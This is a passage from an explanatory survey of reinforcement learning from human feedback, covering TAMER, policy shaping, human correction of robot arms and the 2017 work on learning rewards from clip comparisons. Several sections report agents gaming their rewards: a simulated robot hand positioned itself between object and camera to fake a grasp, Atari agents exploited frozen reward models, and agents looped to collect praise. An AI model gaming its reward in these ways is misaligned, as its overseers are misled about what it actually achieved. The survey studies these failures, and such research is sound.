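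Four methods clearly helped: adding the model's prediction to the reward, adding it to the value estimates, action biasing, and control sharing, in which the TAMER agent chooses the action with a probability that falls over time. With either trainer's model, agents using these methods finished better than Sarsa or TAMER alone. When Knox and Stone ran plain Sarsa for 1,000 episodes, it still did not catch up with most of the successful combinations. Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run. The less successful methods mostly altered the learner at the outset, for example by giving it an extra input or action, which may have disrupted settings the researchers had tuned for the original version.

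Knox and Stone also turned the trainer's model into a potential by rating each state by the best action available in it. This was the safest use of the model in theory, but it had the least effect. They suggest that trainers' feedback reflects which action is better in a given state but carries very little information about which states are better to be in. If so, human feedback can't easily be used in the form that the theorem shows to be safe.

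Good advice can also hurt learning if the agent's initial value estimates are too high. Sarsa on its own learned best when all its estimates began at zero. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, zero is far too high, so the estimate for any action falls once the agent tries it. Untried actions then look better, which usefully encourages the agent to explore. But an agent that follows its trainer's advice tries the recommended actions first, so their estimates fall first. Knox and Stone got better results from the combinations when they started the estimates at about −120, roughly the score of a decent policy.

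In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the four successful methods on Mountain Car and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. One of the researchers trained the cart-pole model. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone on both tasks. Adding the predicted human reward to the task's reward made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight they tried. Adding it to the value estimates gave results in between. They concluded that feedback helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly, and less when it has more effect on what the agent learns from each experience. Two small tasks and three trainers' models are limited support for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. People usually add human reward to the task's reward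 to steer exploration, and action biasing does this without distorting the rewards the agent learns from.

In the same paper, the trainer could step in during learning. The agent gave the human model more weight in the parts of the task where the trainer had recently given feedback, and that weight slowly faded when she stopped. Throughout, Knox and Stone treated the environmental reward as the only definition of good behaviour, and the human model as something that "provides guidance but not an objective".

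### When praise keeps an agent from finishing

They also studied the opposite arrangement, in which a model of the trainer's feedback is the agent's entire reward. As the cake-baking example showed, an agent that maximises return may go on collecting praise instead of finishing. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the "positive circuits" problem. They found that of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten rows a game gave mostly praise.

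The researchers took reward models from all nineteen Mountain Car trainers and had agents maximise the predicted approval with different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all nineteen agents got the worst possible score, never reaching the hilltop in the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, eighteen got that score. Yet all nineteen collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1, where they failed, than at γ = 0, where they drove well.

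Those trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have taught a far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a new experiment in which 42 people each trained a simulated robot with one of five discount factors (γ) to cross a small grid. Success again fell as γ rose, although some trainers tried to adapt by punishing more. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that earned net praise, including half of the models from people who had given mostly punishment.

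*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found a partial remedy. Whenever the robot reached the goal, it was moved back to the start and treated the move as another step in an endless task. It could therefore keep earning praise after reaching the goal, and people could train agents with γ at 0.99 about as successfully as short-sighted ones. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ at 0.99 found another way to the goal. None of those with γ at 0 or 0.7 did, because they had learned a series of approved moves but not where the moves led.

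The remedy required an agent that could recalculate the value of every square many times a second, which is easy with 30 squares. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that mostly updated squares near the robot, as an agent in a larger world would have to. With this planner, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with the planner that updated every square. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, so the robot stayed near them.

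### Policy shaping

All these methods turn "good" and "bad" into numbers on the same scale as the score, and somebody has to choose the scale. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid this by treating each press as evidence about whether an action is the right one. They assume that the trainer knows the right action but that her signal is correct only with probability C, her consistency. If Δ is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals, then

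P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose a trainer has approved of an action three times and disapproved once, so Δ is 2. If C is 0.8, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If C is 0.55, the same feedback gives only 60%, and if C is 0.5 it gives 50%, because the trainer's feedback is then no better than chance.

The agent then multiplies this by its own estimate, as in the policy formula above. Suppose there are two possible actions and the trainer has commented only on this one. If the agent's own experience gives this action a 30% chance of being the better one, the combined probability at C = 0.8 is 87%. If the agent's estimate later falls to 1% as it gathers much more evidence from the score, the combined probability falls to 14%. The agent's own evidence can come to outweigh the trainer's, so nobody has to decide when to stop using the trainer's feedback.

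Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid and Frogger on a four-by-four one. Their simulated teacher was a program that looked up the right action in a hand-prepared list, so they could set how often it answered and how often it was correct, and repeat each test 500 times. The table gives the reward over 300 games of Pac-Man, relative to the same learner without a teacher and scaled by the maximum possible. A negative number means the learner did worse with the teacher.

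| Simulated teacher | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Added to reward | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Answers 10% of the time, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Answers 50% of the time, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Always answers, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |

In Frogger, policy shaping performed best with every teacher except the 55% one, with which policy shaping and action biasing both made almost no difference. The teacher labels here follow the paper's text; its table swaps the settings for the 10% and 55% teachers.

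Control sharing, one of Knox and Stone's two best methods, did worst here. It lets the trainer's model choose a share of the moves outright, which works badly if the model is little better than chance. But the comparison also favours policy shaping, because the researchers gave it the teacher's true consistency and left the other methods tuned for a perfect teacher. When they later tried several reward sizes for action biasing with the 55% teacher in Pac-Man, the best size was zero. Policy shaping in effect makes that adjustment itself, if it is given the right value of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, the teacher was almost no help. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, though the researchers warn that overestimating C can leave an agent with a poor policy if feedback is rare.

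The experiments also produced the loops one would expect from the shaping theorem. With feedback added to the reward, Pac-Man sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost arrived. Frogger has no ghost to interrupt such a loop, so the researchers had to cut the size of the feedback reward to 1 to stop the agent looping.

### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Simulated teachers are the best way to learn how an algorithm behaves at a known error rate, because a human trainer can't be wrong at random exactly 20% of the time for 500 runs. Griffith and colleagues needed one for their comparison. Tests with simulated teachers can also show that a method fails, since a method that doesn't work with random mistakes is unlikely to work with a person's.

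Success with a simulated teacher is weaker evidence. This teacher responded immediately and always about the last action, whereas people respond late, a problem the researchers left for future work. It never got tired, and its standards never changed, unlike those of the people who rated the virtual dog according to what it had done before. In a larger version of Frogger, policy shaping still helped when the other methods had almost no effect, but the agent played 50,000 games and the teacher commented on half its moves. Even at ten moves a game, that would be 250,000 judgements. The result is evidence about interaction efficiency, but it doesn't show whether a person could do the teacher's job.

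The researchers also adjusted the games to suit the algorithm, which assumes that each state has only one right action. When a state had several, they subtracted 10 points from all but one. A real trainer might approve of any of the right actions, or of a different one each day.

*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) argues that simulated tests measure how fast an agent learns but miss factors such as the trainer's frustration. The paper tests its method, which takes spoken advice about actions, both in simulation and with human trainers, and finds that it can outperform policy shaping. Simulation remains common, however. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends policy shaping to neural networks and tests it in simulation, where on average it matched or beat the alternatives.

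### What bad advice costs

A trainer who wrongly believes that a tall stack on the left is good Tetris can do very different amounts of harm, depending on where her feedback enters the learning process. Suppose she gives +1 for each piece placed on the stack, and the agent permanently adds this to the game's reward of one point per cleared row. Each piece has four squares and a row has ten, so even a perfect player averages only 0.4 cleared rows per piece in the long run. Her +1 is more than twice that, so the agent's best policy is to maintain the stack, and more training makes it better at doing so.

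If the trainer's ratings affect only the choice of action, and their weight fades, the agent builds stacks for a while, learns that they clear few rows, and stops. If the ratings enter as a potential, they act as a bad starting estimate. A fixed addition to the value estimates can be just as harmless if the agent corrects the sum Q + βĤ from experience. The bad advice then mainly slows learning, because the environmental reward still determines the agent's objective.

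This protection works only if the agent keeps trying alternatives long enough to discover the mistake, and for a robot or a car, a badly guided trial can mean a collision. Policy shaping is also protected only against random errors. If C is 0.8 and a trainer has approved of the same wrong action 20 times, the formula gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of that action (0.8²⁰ / 0.2²⁰), and the agent may never gather enough evidence to overturn that. Griffith and colleagues' worst teacher was still right slightly more often than not, and Knox and Stone used models from competent trainers. Neither group tested a trainer who was consistently wrong, so the case that agents can outgrow bad advice rests more on mathematics than on experiments.

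It also depends on a correct environmental reward. In the grid experiments, the trainer's approval was the agent's only reward, so fading it out would have left the agent with nothing to learn from.

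## Human correction of robots learning in the physical world

The simulated Frogger agent could play 50,000 games, but a robot arm can't make that many attempts at a task. Each attempt takes real time, someone often has to put the parts back, and a bad movement can damage the arm or whatever it is holding. Interaction efficiency therefore still matters a great deal in robotics. One common way to improve it is to have a person take over the controls when the robot makes a mistake, instead of rating what it did.

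### How HIL-SERL works

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms on tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard. A person first spends around five minutes steering the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The researchers use these examples to train a success detector, a network that uses camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. The person then records 20 to 30 full demonstrations.

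After that the robot practises, acting ten times a second, while the person watches with a hand on a 3D mouse. If the arm gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, she steers it with the mouse for a while, then hands control back. She steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

The learning is off-policy, which means that the robot can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, including the person's. It keeps demonstrations and corrections in one store and everything that happened during practice in another, and each update uses an equal number of examples from the two. For each example, the robot moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action its policy would choose in the next state, s′. These updates spread the value of a success back to the movements that led to it, whether the robot or the person made them.

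When a person takes over, they change the robot's action but not its reward, so the robot can abandon a clumsy correction once it finds something quicker. Faster success earns a higher return because later rewards are discounted. In the memory-card task, the discount factor γ is 0.97. If success is worth 1, finishing on the 83rd action (8.3 seconds), the average for a robot that imitated people, gives a return of about 0.08. Finishing on the 48th (4.8 seconds), the average for the HIL-SERL robot, gives about 0.24.

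Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against long human takeovers that carry the task through to success, especially early in training, because they lead the robot to overestimate how well it was doing.

### Results and baselines

The researchers trained twelve policies, and each succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. The table shows half of them.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
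|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7% across the twelve tasks. For ten of them, the baseline was HG-DAgger, which copies people's corrections instead of learning from their outcomes. HG-DAgger had as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many corrections, so most of the gap must come from how each method used the corrections. For the other two tasks, Jenga and object flipping, the baselines copied complete demonstrations.

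Live correction was essential for some tasks and unnecessary for others. Without any human data, the robot never succeeded at the three tasks tested that way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 48% on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. The Jenga robot also received no corrections, because the whip moves too fast for a person to help.

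A hundred successes in a row make a failure rate above about 3% unlikely, but only under the test conditions. The memory card was already in the gripper, and its starting position varied by only a few centimetres. Each policy does only one task, and Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test their robots in unstructured surroundings.

### What a correction means

When a person takes over from a robot, they show it what to do and also that they disliked what it was doing. HIL-SERL does not explicitly use the information about what the person disliked. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses both by turning each takeover into preference comparisons, in which the person's movement is preferred to the one the robot had planned.

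*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 40,000 steps of correction, which the study compared with the values learned by a well-trained policy. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and its last action before a takeover was typically no worse than its actions at other times. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations, and often followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

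This is a reason not to treat corrections as right answers. Q-OIL instead gives the robot a small bonus for every step under human control, to encourage it to explore nearby. An ordinary learner would also credit that bonus to the mistake that made the person take over, and might learn to get stuck so that a person takes over again. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other contains only task reward, and the first uses it to estimate the value of everything after the current step. The bonus therefore stays on the corrected steps, and it matters less as takeovers become rare. In simulations with only one estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

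On three real tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. One person made all the corrections on the real robot, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts. When the researchers added Q-OIL to a robot model already trained on other data, it completed a two-armed task, putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, in half of 30 attempts. The best alternative method never completed the task.

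*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections to improve the robot's value estimates. The system separately learns from successful human experience how much a human-like action is worth in each situation, and uses that value as a floor for the robot's estimate. If the floor is 0.6, training raises an estimate of 0.2 but can leave an estimate of 0.8 unchanged. The system also marks down up to ten actions the robot took just before each takeover. A "fence" keeps the policy close to actions that people have taken but lets it choose among them by value.

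On five real tasks, including plugging into a power strip and routing a two-branched cable, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice and ended with success rates between 91.7% and 100%. Without the value floor and the markdowns, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%. Adding a penalty for departing from the human-like action, even inside the fence, left the robot at 45% success when the normal version had reached 90%, though that comparison rests on one training run each. Such a permanent penalty has the same fault as a trainer's bonus permanently added to the reward. The fence carries some of the same risk: on gear assembly, the robot did better without it, succeeding every time and in about half as many steps.

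Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *E2HiL* that some human corrections are better left out of training. A policy's entropy measures how varied its choices are, and if it falls too fast, the robot settles on one way of acting before it has tried enough others. Their method estimates how strongly each example would change the entropy and updates the policy using only those between the 5th and 90th percentiles. Most of the discarded examples came from people. In one task, the average human example had about fifty times as much influence on entropy as the average example from the robot's own exploration, so a few misleading corrections could do a lot of harm. Discarding the same proportion of examples at random did not work as well.

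Deng and colleagues report that success rose 24.9% and interventions fell 9.3% compared with earlier methods, over ten tasks on two types of robot arm. They mix relative gains with percentage points, so the six tasks for which they give full figures are easier to interpret. On those six tasks, adding E2HiL to HIL-SERL raised average success from 66.7% to 84.2% and cut the share of steps under human control from 59.4% to 50%.

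### The cost of human attendance

A person who has to watch one robot for two hours can't train many robots, and she reacts more slowly as she tires. Her time at the controls is only part of the human effort, and researchers differ in how they count the rest. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) records 42 seconds of intervention during about 23 minutes of robot practice on a test-tube task. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) counts all supervised time, including time spent only watching. By that measure, the test-tube session would count as at least 23 minutes of human time, over thirty times as much.

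Sharing one person among several robots reduces the human time each robot needs. In *Zetta-RSR*, one operator supervised four robots, and collecting 600 attempts took six or seven hours. The 300 initial demonstrations had taken 32 person-hours, so supervision took less human time than demonstration in that project. *HELP* (2026) describes two people looking after twelve robots, one taking over remotely through a headset and the other resetting equipment on site. *Reverse to Advance* estimates that ten robots on the test-tube task would need 31% of one operator's time, but this is based on an average from a single robot, and several robots may need help at once.

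A stronger answer to the objection is to do without live corrections. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with rules based on one recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, moves the arm back if it strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. The interventions stop permanently once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten of them.

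AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on all six test tasks. The table compares its training time with that of HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a live person.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
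| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

So live correction isn't always necessary, even for tasks with awkward contact. But the test was easy for a recording because nothing changed position between attempts. Liu and colleagues varied the starting position only in a further experiment with the plug, by up to three centimetres. They also say that one recording can't help a robot recover from many different kinds of failure. AutoSERL removed the person from the controls, but people still had to judge and label the successes by hand during training.

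Giving feedback can also interrupt people who have other work to do. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers 20 studies of robots working with people, most with fewer than 25 participants. It also reports a virtual reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates while a robot made deliveries. Some participants could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the robot's distance from others whenever they liked. The rest had to give feedback after every third crate the robot took away.

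The prompted group answered 9.2 times on average, and the group that volunteered answers did so 5.2 times. The researchers found no clear difference in mental workload or time per answer, and concluded that prompting produced more data without extra effort. That conclusion seems too strong, since giving 76% more answers at a similar speed takes more time in total, and the workload estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The prompted answers were also less useful. They were 93% positive, compared with 78% for the volunteered ones, and were a much weaker guide to how safe people later said they had felt. People may have been more inclined to approve because the prompts appeared just as the robot finished a job. Nobody trained a robot on these answers, so it is unknown whether the volunteered ones would produce a better robot.

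### Checking success without asking the trainer

The checks for success in the assembly tasks, like the row count in Tetris, do not depend on the trainer's opinion. Anyone can see whether the memory card is in its slot. Luo, Xu and colleagues also switched on the computer their robot had assembled, and it started.

During training, though, the robot learns from the success detector, which can be wrong. The detectors in HIL-SERL were 95–97% accurate on test images, but an attempt can last 100 steps. If a detector mistook a random 3% of failure images for successes, about 95% of failed 100-step attempts would earn a reward at some point. Real errors tend to occur in particular positions rather than at random, since the robots would hardly have learned otherwise. A robot seeking reward may find those positions and return to them. The researchers collected extra examples to correct such errors,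 and a human observer can catch the rest in the final test.

Such tests are good evidence that a particular policy works, but weaker evidence that one training method is better than another. Four groups ran HIL-SERL and got very different results.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues, its designers | 12 | 100% on all |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 100% on all |
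| Deng and colleagues (full figures) | 6 | 55% to 85% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 0% to 16.7% |

In the last group's tests, even HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on every task, the reverse of the original result. The tasks, robots, training times and human operators all differed, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The gains reported for the 2026 methods probably depend on these choices too.

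### When several motions succeed

A success detector gives the same result for a robot that sets the table carefully as for one that swings a knife past someone's face while setting it. Similarly, the robot in the virtual workshop stopped automatically before any collision, but this did not guarantee that people felt safe near it.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People who compared pairs of paths preferred shorter, smoother ones that kept a safer distance from obstacles. The method adds a model of these preferences to the task's own reward. This is the same formula as in reward shaping, but here the human term is meant to change which policy is best. Fading it out, the standard protection against a trainer's mistakes, would therefore also remove the preferences from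 the robot's objective.

People may also find it hard to say which motion they prefer overall if one is faster and the other safer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two attempts on each. A single reward model learns to score an attempt on any named quality, and the robot learns to act according to a set of target scores, which users can change later without retraining it. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall preferences. In one task the robot set a table, and people judged whether everything was there and how formal the setting looked. Formality needs a human judge, though a camera can confirm that the plates are in place.

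*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that mistakes about preferences can also be dangerous when a robot is strong enough to hurt someone. It describes a humanoid controller that takes a safe force limit as a separate input, between 5 and 15 newtons in training, so people can lower the limit without retraining the robot.

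## The 2017 experiments that learned a reward from human comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for what makes a table look formal, so a robot can only learn it from people. Researchers were using comparisons to define the goal in problems like this several years before they applied large neural networks to them. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that a numerical reward can be arbitrary, citing earlier work on medical treatment that scored a patient's death as −60. Its agent learned to rank possible actions from statements that one action was better than another, which are useful even if neither action is the best. In the tests, on Mountain Car and a balancing task, a program rather than a person made the comparisons, by playing out each action in simulation and comparing the ordinary rewards.

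Two projects from 2012 compared longer stretches of behaviour. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed an expert, which was also a program, two short runs from the same starting state. The agent chose its questions so that it needed as few questions as possible. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked for comparisons of whole runs and assumed that the reward was a simple function of hand-chosen features.

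Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to video games played from the screen image and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. The agent's objective came only from people, but the engineering problem was to ask them for as little feedback as possible. An Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody can watch all of it the way TAMER's trainers watched their agents. The researchers therefore asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

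### Three processes running at once

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy in the simulator to maximise the reward model's output. In the second, a program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The third trains the reward model on these answers, excluding the "can't tells", and sends the updated model to the first process.

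To choose the questions, the researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the person those on which the models' predictions differed most. This is a reasonable way to save labels, but on some tasks random pairs did better.

People need a moment to understand any scene, so judging very short clips wastes their time, while a long clip provides less information per frame. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest length at which the time to judge a clip grew roughly linearly with its length. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent.

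### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives every moment of behaviour a number, but people only say which of two clips they prefer. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. If R₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards in clip 1, and R₂ the sum in clip 2, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

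The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% if the sums are equal, 73% if clip 1's sum is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

People also make mistakes, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. For a reward difference of 1, the prediction is then 71% instead of 73%.

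Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which for each answer is

loss = −log(predicted probability of the person's choice)

With a difference of 1, the loss is 0.35 if the person picks the favoured clip and 1.23 if they pick the other. The loss for a tie is the average of the two. The 10% assumption matters most when the model is confident. If clip 1 is ahead by 10 and the person picks clip 2 by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and fitting that one mistake may distort the model's other predictions. With the 10% assumption, the loss is 3.

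Each comparison covers whole clips, so the model has to infer from many overlapping examples which moment made a clip better. If people keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else they contain, the model can reduce its loss by giving that event a high reward.

Comparisons also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises both sums equally if the clips are the same length, so the predictions don't change. This is harmless when every episode lasts equally long, but when the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant encourages it to keep going and a negative one encourages it to stop. The researchers rescaled the rewards to average zero and removed early endings from their tasks, though the reason they gave for removing early endings was that an episode that ends when the robot falls reveals part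 of the goal.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

The researchers first chose tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to grade it. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm compared pairs of clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. As a baseline, a simulated teacher chose whichever clip earned more of the true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated teacher's to equally useful, depending on the task. Agents trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually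 led to success.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. With simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers were usually about as good as simulated ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback couldn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

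Human comparisons worked better than the simulated teacher's on a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers told the contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful, so some of the credit belongs to the researchers for their instructions.

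In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the true reward. Points come from overtaking, which an agent that starts by driving at random rarely manages, so it learns little from the score. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This is reward shaping, though here it was part of the learned objective rather than an addition to the score. The advantage was specific to A3C, the learning algorithm in these experiments, which explores poorly in Enduro. Another algorithm, DQN, reached comparable results from the score alone.

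Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used DQN with learned rewards in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their comparison with the 2017 agents, which used simulated answers for both, shows how much the results depend on the learning algorithm.

| Game | A3C, 5,500 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
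| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

A low score in such an experiment may therefore mean that the reward model is poor, or only that the agent failed to find behaviour the model would have rewarded.

The human results in the 2017 study are less certain than the simulated ones. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the others average three or five runs. On two robotics tasks, one author gave the feedback because the team was short of time. The contractors also had detailed guides to what counted as good, so the tests measured how well people could convey a goal the researchers had already written down. Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers were in a similar position.

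### Backflips and the cost of labels

Christiano and colleagues then tried behaviours that had no existing reward. With 900 comparisons, the hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. With 800, another robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, training the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. It produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant than the one learned from human feedback.

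The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye, which is good enough for a backflip. But they knew what kinds of answers the algorithm needed, so their success is weak evidence that an ordinary user could teach a new behaviour as quickly.

In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. People judging by eye had rewarded the appearance of a grasp, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake. The researchers noticed and added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do this because the hand's true position was easy to check.

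Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing and five hours of labelling, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. This conclusion depends on how much the labellers are paid. At $100 an hour, five hours of a specialist's time would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing.

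Christiano and colleagues report that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, but the abstract of their conference version gives about 0.1%. For the Atari games, the higher figure is closer. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

### When the labels stop

The researchers also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

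The early clips came from agents that played badly, so the reward model was trained on only part of what matters in the game. As the policy changed, the agent reached situations that the comparisons had not covered, and the model's predictions there were unreliable. A simulated teacher judged the clips in this experiment without error, so the failure came from when the researchers requested comparisons, not from the quality of the judgments.

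Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from comparisons as in the 2017 work. The recordings roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and made it possible to learn games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent exploring on its own almost never scores.

After successful runs, the researchers froze the finished reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They found loopholes in the reward models, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Researchers later studied the same pattern in language models, calling it over-optimisation.

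People can close a loophole in the learned reward if they keep comparing clips during training. Once the agent starts to exploit it, the behaviour appears in the clips, the judges mark it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewards it. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score when labelling continued, and concluded that feedback during training prevents lasting exploitation in Atari. This works only if the judges can see from a two-second clip that something is wrong, which the simulated teacher always could because it read the true score.

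Human judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added random errors at that rate to simulated answers, performance fell only slightly in most games. Consistent errors did more damage. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards kept it repeating fruitless behaviour.

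These judges rewarded signs of progress, which had helped in Enduro. But progress towards overtaking leads to overtaking, while an agent can keep hitting a ball, or appear to explore, without getting closer to its goal. An algorithm couldn't phase out these hints either, because they were part of the agent's only objective.

Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is. The answer is the same whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. This was one reason Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored only 500 in Seaquest, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward. It never learned to bring its submarine to the surface, which earns far more than shooting enemies.

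Without the hidden game scores, the researchers would have found these failures much harder to detect.

### Whether people add up rewards

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the greater sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argued that people often judge clips by something else. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who had developed TAMER, were on the team.

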